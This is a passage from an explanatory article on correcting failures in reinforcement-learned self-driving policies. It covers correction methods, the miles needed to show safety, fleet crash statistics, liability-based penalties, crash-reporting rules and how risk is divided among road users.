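SAGE did much better than standard reinforcement learning, but the fear signal may not explain all of the improvement. Some of it could have come from having an expert to copy, in this case another trained policy, or from a more sensible crash penalty. The basic reward deducted only 1 point for a crash, apparently as much as the car earned for one metre of progress. SAGE replaced the value of a crash with a large negative number, chosen so that any drive ending in a crash would score below any safe one.

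A second experiment is closer to the problem of repair. After 1,000 training drives on one simulated route, Hu and colleagues switched the policies to a different route. Success rates dropped sharply for the two comparison methods and much less for SAGE, whose fear signal rose and triggered the expert more often. But that expert had already trained on the new route, and a developer facing a new kind of failure may not have an expert already trained on it.

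The policy most needs help when sensors fail or a scene is very unusual. Hu and colleagues warn that the fear signal can also be wrong in those conditions, so the expert may take over late.

### Replaying old corrections

*Learning from Mistakes* deals with forgetting more directly, by training on old corrections along with new ones. The researchers started with a policy that scores 4,096 possible four-second paths and picks one. In each round, the policy drives through the scenes of a nuPlan benchmark. The method collects moments before a failure, moments around a time-to-collision below one second, and moments when the car waited while the human driver moved, or the reverse. For a collision or a departure from the road, it goes back four seconds.

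For each of those moments, it then checks whether any path in the library would still be acceptable. If none would, it discards the moment, because training on it would only teach the policy to choose among bad options. Otherwise it scores the acceptable paths and uses the best ones as corrections.

The human recording counts for less as the car strays farther from it. Similarity to the human's path makes up 80% of the score when the car is close to where the human was and 5% when it is farther away. At greater distances, similarity doesn't count, because a path that suited the human's position could now lead into a wall.

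The policy trains on a sum of four terms:

loss = new corrections + old corrections + 0.25 × drift from old scores + 0.25 × human driving

The old corrections come from a memory of at most 4,096 moments, divided about evenly among types of scene and failure so that common failures don't push out rare ones. The drift term also keeps the policy's scores for the other paths close to their earlier values, including its scores for the bad ones.

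*Learning from Mistakes* gives these results for 272 difficult nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic. The last column is for a version trained only on each round's new corrections.

| Round | Overall score | Collision score | Progress score | Overall score, new corrections only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.7 | 75.6 | 94.8 | 60.7 |
| 1 | 71.6 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 78.6 | 91.5 | 87.8 | 75.4 |
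| 3 | 80.7 | 94.9 | 88.9 | 76.1 |
| 4 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| 5 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 76.2 |

The overall score kept rising with the old corrections, but without them the policy lost more than three points in the fifth round, which is consistent with forgetting.

The separate scores are less reassuring. The first round made the car much safer but also much slower, and later rounds had to restore its progress. Between the third and fifth rounds, the collision score fell by 1.7 points while progress rose by 2.9. The drop in the collision score amounts to only four or five more scenes with an at-fault collision, so it may be chance. But a developer who looked only at the overall score would have released the fifth version without noticing the drop, so a regression test should report safety separately.

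The policy also trained on the same scenes used to score it. The results therefore show that it can correct known mistakes and retain the corrections, which is useful for repair, but not how it would drive in new places. Merely having seen the right answers can't account for the gain, because training the policy on the human recordings of those scenes raised its score by only 0.1.

### Changing the policy only in recoverable states

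Recoverability policy editing avoids retraining the original network at all. Its weights stay fixed, and a second network learns corrections that apply only in certain situations:

new action = original action + g × correction

The gate g is 0 or 1. When it is 0, the car drives exactly as before, so nothing can be forgotten.

Two more networks control the gate. The first estimates whether the original policy would stay safe from the current situation. It learns from simulated drives, where every moment of a drive counts as unsafe if the drive ends with the car colliding or leaving the road, and as safe otherwise. The second estimates whether the corrections could return the car to a situation where the original policy is safe, and gives higher values to quicker returns.

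The gate opens when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1, and it closes when the first rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps the gate from rapidly opening and closing. The method thus changes the car's behaviour only in recoverable states, where the original policy would eventually crash but a better action can still prevent the crash.

The researchers tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenes. The original policy crashed or left the road in 244 of them. For comparison, they retrained the whole network by reinforcement learning on the same unsafe training scenes. The last column is calculated from their results.

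| Method | Unsafe scenes repaired | Safe scenes kept safe | Unsafe scenes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | – | – | 244 |
| Retraining the whole network | 111 of 244 (45.5%) | 871 of 1,464 (59.5%) | 726 |
| Recoverability editing | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 1,451 of 1,464 (99.1%) | 140 |

Retraining repaired almost as many scenes but tripled the total number of unsafe ones, which is an example of the seesaw. It was a weak baseline, though, because the policy was retrained only on scenes it had failed. A careful developer would also include ordinary driving or old corrections.

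*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* reports a 48% reduction in safety incidents. That figure includes the repaired scenes but not the 13 that became unsafe. With those 13 included, the reduction is 43%.

Those 13 scenes would matter more on ordinary roads, where far fewer situations are dangerous. If the edit repaired unsafe scenes and broke safe ones at the same rates as in the test, it would break more scenes than it repaired wherever fewer than about 1.8% of scenes were unsafe to begin with. The rate of new failures should be lower in ordinary driving because the gate, which opened at some point in 5.8% of the already safe test scenes, would open less often. A developer would still need to measure that rate on routine traffic before release.

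The researchers also prove that the edited policy never crashes under three assumptions:

- the current situation and the car's action completely determine what happens next;
- every disturbance, such as another driver running a red light, leaves the car in a situation that is either safe under the original policy or recoverable;
- the gate knows exactly which situations those are.

Real traffic doesn't satisfy the first assumption, since a pedestrian may or may not step out from behind a van. The second excludes crashes that nobody could avoid. The third fails in practice because the gate relies on estimates from networks trained on drives of limited length. The proof gives a reason for the design, but the 140 remaining failures are better evidence of how it performs.

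The definition of safety is also narrow. In the red-light scene described earlier, the corrections helped the car avoid a vehicle coming from the side by speeding it up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s. The gate's training labels cover only collisions and leaving the road, so they don't discourage a correction that takes the car through a red light. A developer would have to add running a red light to the definition of failure.

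### How many miles it takes

A repaired car that drives without incident might be safe or might have been lucky. If deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in N miles is

e^(−λN)

This falls to 5% when λN is about 3. After N miles without a death, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a car does better takes

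3 / (1.2 / 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

without a single death. Showing that it is five times as safe takes 1.25 billion.

Waymo has passed 200 million driverless miles. If nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the national average. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed someone in another vehicle. If that death counts, the distance needed to show a rate below the national average rises from 250 million miles to about 395 million. Before looking at the data, a developer should decide whether to count such deaths.

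The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same for the whole distance. A fleet driving an assumed five million miles a week would need 50 weeks to cover 250 million miles, and Waymo would normally release new software in that time. Adding up miles from different versions makes sense only if each version is at least as safe as the last. Regression tests are supposed to establish that, so the mileage can't replace them.

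Counting encounters is a better way to check a specific repair than counting miles. If the fleet passed 3,000 closed freeway lanes and entered none, the failure rate would probably be below one in 1,000. Waymo's June recall report lists the cars that entered construction zones but not how many closures the fleet handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate a rate from it.

Events like the Cruise crash are too rare for a company to check a repair by counting encounters. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Confirming the repair by ordinary driving would take 30 million to 300 million miles, so the company had to rely on simulation and staged tests.

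Small physical experiments have the same limit. The ground robot that Hu and colleagues trained with SAGE reached its goal in all 20 attempts at each of four indoor tasks, but 20 successes at a task only show that the robot's failure rate on that task is probably below about 15%.

### What fleet crash rates can show

The main published comparisons count different events and use different baselines.

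| Fleet and source | What it counts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, from Waymo | Crashes with serious injuries | Human drivers | More than ten times fewer |
| Waymo, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Crashes serious enough to report to the police | Human drivers in the same areas | 68% lower rate |
| Tesla with Autopilot, from Tesla | Mainly crashes that set off an airbag or other restraint | Teslas without Autopilot; all American drivers | One per 6.36 million miles, against one per 993,000 and one per 702,000 |

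The insurance institute's figure is the strongest evidence in the table, because the institute is independent of Waymo and compared drivers in the same places. Waymo's figure may also be right, since a car can be better at avoiding serious crashes than minor ones, but the company chose the comparison.

Tesla's figures, from its report for the third quarter of 2025, measure the software and a human driver together, because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system and the person supervising it could prevent a crash. Drivers also use it mostly on main roads, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and the national average used for comparison includes older cars and crashes that Tesla's count would leave out. The data can't separate the software's effect from the effects of the driver and the road.

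None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of crash penalties. Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in their sensors, maps, validation layer, operating limits, remote assistance and policy training, and they don't drink or get tired. A company could remove every crash penalty from training and still have a lower crash rate than human drivers if the validation layer blocked enough dangerous paths.

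Isolating the penalty's effect would require driving two versions of the same software in the same conditions, one trained with the penalty and one without. At Waymo's rate of one police-reportable crash per 780,000 miles, if the penalty halved crashes, the difference would start to be distinguishable from chance after about 18 million miles with each version. If the penalty prevented one crash in ten, each version would need about 570 million miles, and the test would still have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

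## Who bears the risk of learning from failure

Testing that takes millions of miles on public roads can endanger people who never agreed to take part. Passengers accept the terms of service and safety drivers accept a job, but pedestrians can't opt out. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser describe other road users as part of "natural experiments" in which they help perfect the technology while potentially risking their own lives.

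### Testing among people who never agreed

The objection to such testing comes from medicine, where researchers normally need a patient's agreement before trying an unproven treatment. Developers cannot get agreement from everyone on a street, so on this view they should first learn all they can in simulation and on closed tracks.

Legislatures accept the risk of teenage learners on behalf of other road users, who never consented to it, and the usual argument is that they can do the same for self-driving cars. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a learner's bad habit affects one car, while a software fault affects every car that runs the software. For example, seven Waymo cars drove into the same kind of closed freeway lane on one day.

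Simulation can't remove all the risk, since a simulator doesn't include dangers its builders never thought of. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much evidence a company needs before each step towards driverless operation, and whether anyone outside the company checks it.

Before a car drives alone, the safety driver bears some of the risk. TechCrunch found more than 20 injuries to test drivers in workplace safety data for Waymo and Zoox, many involving hard braking, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* adds that the investigation covered 2024 and 2025, and that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after an unexplained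 braking event.

Without the number of hours driven, these figures don't give an injury rate, and they don't show whether a learned policy did the braking. But they do show that collision penalties can miss injuries. A car that brakes violently and unnecessarily can give its driver whiplash without hitting anything, and so receive no collision penalty. Unless the reward also counts injuries inside the car, it will probably deduct only a small amount for discomfort.

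Safety drivers also carry legal risk. The driver in Uber's fatal Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable.

### The cost of waiting

Delay has victims too, although nobody can name them. In 2017, Kalra and Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them:

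| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

With early introduction, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures, and in the near term in most of them.

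Little of the benefit comes from the years when the cars are only slightly better than people. Suppose, as a rough check, that 37,000 people would otherwise die each year, the cars' share of miles rises by two percentage points a year, and their safety advantage grows steadily from 10% to 90% over the first 15 years. The cars would save about 53,000 lives by 2035, a small part of the 1.1 million. Most of the rest depends on starting early, which gives the cars more time to replace human drivers and, in the model, to improve.

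The argument depends heavily on whether driving on public roads is what makes the cars safer. Kalra and Groves assumed that more miles bring faster improvement. If developers could reach the same level of safety by 2035 mainly through simulation, waiting until then would lead to far fewer additional deaths than waiting until 2040, though it would still delay adoption.

Fleet experience since 2017 supports some of the assumptions better than others. Waymo seems to have easily exceeded the 10% threshold. Waymo's own estimate, reported in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, is that through the end of 2025 its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Understanding AI also reviewed 78 serious crashes from the months just before and after the end of 2025, and concluded that Waymo probably couldn't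 have prevented most of them.

Other companies' cars may not be as safe as human drivers. Fortune (2026) reported that human drivers were four times safer than Tesla's Austin robotaxis by Tesla's own metrics. That comparison rests on fewer than 15 crashes, so the true ratio could be quite different. Even so, one company's safety record can't justify another's early release.

The record on improvement is mixed. Public driving revealed that Waymo's cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes, which simulation had evidently not fixed, but the first recall didn't end the problem. Adoption has also been much slower than in the early case. Waymo's driverless fleet had about 4,500 cars in late 2026.

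Kalra herself didn't recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right moment was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Cruise is an example of what she feared, since General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis about 14 months after the dragging crash. (Kalra's husband was a co-founder of the robotics company Nuro at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that it had no influence on the work.)

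Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that there are many better ways to prevent road deaths, even if the cars turn out to be safer. The RAND model compares introducing self-driving cars early with introducing them later, not with spending the same money and political effort on safer streets. A country could introduce the cars and make its streets safer, so his argument weakens the case for introducing the cars quickly more than the case for introducing them at all.

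### When damages set the penalty

Someone who never agreed to the risk can at least claim compensation after a crash, which gives the company a reason to prevent crashes. Di and colleagues suggest including this liability cost in the reward. The car would then avoid a risky overtake because the expected cost of an accident outweighs the time saved.

This works only as well as damages match the harm. Suppose a collision with a cyclist does $1 million of harm, including pain, lost earnings and the cost to emergency services. The company pays $600,000 when it is liable, because some of those losses fall on people who don't sue. Under strict liability it pays for every crash it causes. Under fault-based liability it pays only if it also failed to take due care, which a court finds in 30% of cases. Its expected payment is then

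0.3 × $600,000 = $180,000

Now let the car save ten seconds by squeezing past the cyclist. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about 5.6 cents.

| Basis of the penalty | Crash penalty | Largest added crash risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Full social harm | $1,000,000 | 1 in 18 million |
| Strict liability | $600,000 | 1 in 11 million |
| Fault-based liability | $180,000 | 1 in 3.2 million |

A policy trained on expected damages under the fault rule would accept more than five times as much risk to the cyclist as it should. The 30% is an average over all crashes, though. If courts always treated squeezing past the cyclist as careless, the penalty for a crash during that manoeuvre would be $600,000 under either rule.

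The penalty can also be too large. If the company expects bad publicity to cost it $50 million after any collision with a cyclist, the car should refuse the manoeuvre whenever the added risk is above one in 900 million. It would often stay behind bicycles, delaying its passengers and the drivers behind it.

Liability probably affects most driving policies indirectly, through managers' decisions about testing, release and where the cars may drive. Insurance weakens the incentive to prevent crashes if the premium doesn't depend on how well the software drives.

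Damages create another problem when two self-driving cars collide. Suppose each car suffers $10,000 of damage and each owner has to pay for the other's. The payments cancel out, so each owner ends up only $10,000 worse off after a crash that did $20,000 of harm. The legal economist Steven Shavell proposed a rule, called "double liability", under which owners are strictly liable but pay the state. Each owner would then bear their own loss and also pay $10,000, so each would lose $20,000, the full harm from the crash. Shavell showed that such a rule could give owners the right incentives for both how safely and how much their cars drive. Di and colleagues consider it somewhat unrealistic, and one drawback is that the injured get nothing from it.

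### Judging results or conduct

Economists have long studied how to motivate a worker whom the employer can't always watch. The employer can pay for results, which depend partly on luck, or monitor the work itself. Di and colleagues apply this distinction to driving. They class reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end as outcome-based, because nobody specifies how to get the result, and copying human drivers as behaviour-based. Reinforcement learning with frequent rewards for things like headway is a hybrid, so most of the driving rewards described earlier fall into this category.

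The best approach for a task depends on whether someone can specify the right behaviour in advance and how easily they can measure the result. Stopping at a red light is easy to specify. For merging, checking whether the car merged safely is easier than writing down every correct movement.

The two kinds of law resemble the two kinds of training, since strict liability depends on the damage and fault-based liability also depends on the conduct. But the legal rule doesn't determine the training method, because a company can train by imitation and still face strict liability.

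Judging conduct gives a steadier signal than judging outcomes. If a car that passes a parked van too fast hits a pedestrian on one pass in 1,000, and each crash does $1 million of harm, a strict outcome rule charges nothing 999 times and $1 million once. A fine of $1,000 for each fast pass has the same average cost and gives feedback every time. However, whoever sets the fine has to know what speed is too fast for that street, and the fine gives no incentive to drive more safely than the standard requires. A fault rule likewise gives a company whose cars meet the standard of care no further reason to take precautions that courts don't examine, or to drive fewer miles.

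Agency theory also offers a way to remove some of the luck from outcomes by comparing agents that faced the same conditions. If every car in a city has more near misses during an ice storm, a car with only the average increase probably didn't drive worse than the others. Di and colleagues suggest adding relative performance to the reward when several cars train together, but they haven't tested it. Comparing cars this way could also hide a fault that they all share.

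### When a crash is expensive to describe

Any rule that penalizes a developer for crashes also makes it riskier for the developer to share information about them. A detailed account can help other developers avoid the same failure, but a claimant's lawyer, a journalist or a competitor can also use it against the developer that shared it.

The main American rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025. It applies if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it. Companies have five days to report a crash that:

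- kills someone or sends someone to hospital;
- involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- sets off an airbag;
- leaves a vehicle needing a tow, if the car was self-driving and not merely driver-assisted.

Companies must report less serious self-driving car crashes monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or it was the only vehicle involved. The order's definition of a crash includes contributing to someone else's collision by steering or braking, so a company must also report a qualifying crash between two other vehicles if its car allegedly provoked it. Many collision penalties used in training don't cover crashes that the car provokes without touching anything.

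A company that reports a crash late, incompletely or untruthfully faces fines of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. But companies may ask the regulator to keep confidential the three items an outside developer would most need to learn from a crash: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative.

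Tesla's reports show how much the interpretation of a crash can depend on the written narrative. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the company had asked for redactions until its newer filings, which described two Austin crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In one, the operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence, and in the other, the operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. It would be wrong to count these crashes as errors by the driving policy, because a person made the final decisions.

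Early reports can also be wrong, because companies have to file them before verifying the facts and then update them when they learn more. Fortune describes a Tesla report that initially listed "property damage only". A later correction isn't evidence of concealment, and NHTSA expects updates to about 4% of the five-day reports on self-driving cars. In the more serious Cruise case, the company admitted in 2024 that it had filed a report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

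In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses or fleet mileage, so the public data alone isn't enough to calculate crash rates. It also rejected independent verification of the reports as unnecessary for now, partly because checking would delay them, and said it follows up on individual crashes when needed. Consumer Reports criticised the order for no longer requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes when a vehicle being towed is the only reason they would qualify.

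Raw crash counts can penalise thorough reporting, because a company that reports every scrape will look worse than an equally safe one that misses half of them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* estimated that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police.

A company can publish a vague crash report without harming its own training, since its engineers still have the sensor logs. But training can suffer if the company's internal records are also inaccurate. Suppose abrupt braking contributes to ten crashes, and staff who worry about lawsuits record four of them as entirely the other driver's fault. If the training system uses those labels, the total penalty for abrupt braking falls by 40%. Raising the penalty for the other six would restore the total, but if the missing four were all rear-end crashes, the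 policy still wouldn't learn to avoid that kind of crash. Incentives could plausibly have this effect, though outsiders would have difficulty finding out how often it happens.

Aviation deals with the same conflict by investigating causes separately from blame. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to understand and reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold or falsify certain safety information. This combination makes sense for training because it lowers a company's risk in explaining a crash and raises its risk in hiding one. Some risk in explaining a crash will remain, since police and courts can still pursue their own cases. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so its results can't be judged yet.

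The US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't assign legal liability either, investigated the Uber crash in Tempe. In its public report, it traced the late braking to specific features of the software. Those details are far more useful to another developer than an entry in a crash database. But the board investigates only a small number of crashes, so its work can't replace routine reporting.

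### Dividing risk between road users

Even if a penalty matches the total harm, it doesn't determine who suffers that harm. A self-driving car rarely has to choose whom to hit, as in the familiar trolley problem. But it constantly chooses how much room to leave on each side, and each choice moves a little risk from one person to another. In 2019, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan called this the "statistical trolley dilemma". They compared it to bull bars, the metal frames that protect the front of a vehicle and make it more dangerous to pedestrians. The harm from bull bars is visible in casualty figures, though no single crash proves that fitting one was a bad idea.

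Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The table gives illustrative numbers of serious injuries per billion such passes. Driving very close to the lorry also endangers the cyclist, because a collision could throw the car back across the road.

| Car's position | Passengers | Cyclists | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
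| In between | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Very close to the lorry | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If every injury carries the same penalty, the car drives close to the cyclist, because that gives the lowest total penalty. If an injury to a cyclist counts more than 1.5 times as much as one to a passenger, the car moves to the middle position, where two fewer cyclists and three more passengers are injured per billion passes. The weights in the reward are enough to cause this change, even if nobody writes a rule about whose life matters more.

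Companies have a commercial reason to favour passengers. In a 2016 study, the same three researchers found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred not to ride in them. Setting the penalties by expected damages would introduce another bias, because courts base damages partly on lost earnings. A car that could tell where it was would then give more room to people in wealthy neighbourhoods.

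Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, at the Technical University of Munich, published a planner in 2023 that makes the division of risk explicit. For each possible path, it estimates every person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. It then combines five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of who created the danger, and stay below a maximum acceptable risk. They demonstrated the planner in selected traffic situations and analysed the effects of the principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Their work shows that a car can make these trade-offs in ordinary driving as well as in staged dilemmas, but not that the planner would reduce injuries on real roads, where the estimates of probability and harm could be badly wrong.

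One objection concerns equality. Take a simplified score that uses only two of the five principles:

score = total risk + w × difference in risk

The car picks the position with the lowest score. With w = 1, that is the middle position, which scores 7 + 1 = 8, while the others score 10 each. With w = 4, the scores are 22, 11 and 10, so the car picks the last position, very close to the lorry. The passenger and the cyclist are both worse off there than in the middle position, and the only advantage is that they are equally badly off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality. The Munich planner's other principles should prevent most such choices if their weights are large enough, but someone still has to set those weights.

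The principle about who created the danger is also hard to apply. It seems fair to give less weight to a speeding driver's risk, but much less fair to do the same for a child who created the danger by running into the road.

How a policy trained by reinforcement learning divides risk among road users depends on how often each kind appears in training, as well as on the reward weights. If cyclists appear a tenth as often in the training scenes as on real roads, injuries to them contribute only a tenth as much to the average return as they should. Making the penalty for hitting a cyclist five times as high would still give cyclists only half the intended weight. To find out how a policy divides risk, a developer therefore has to count injuries and near misses separately for each kind of road user, in traffic with a realistic mix of people.
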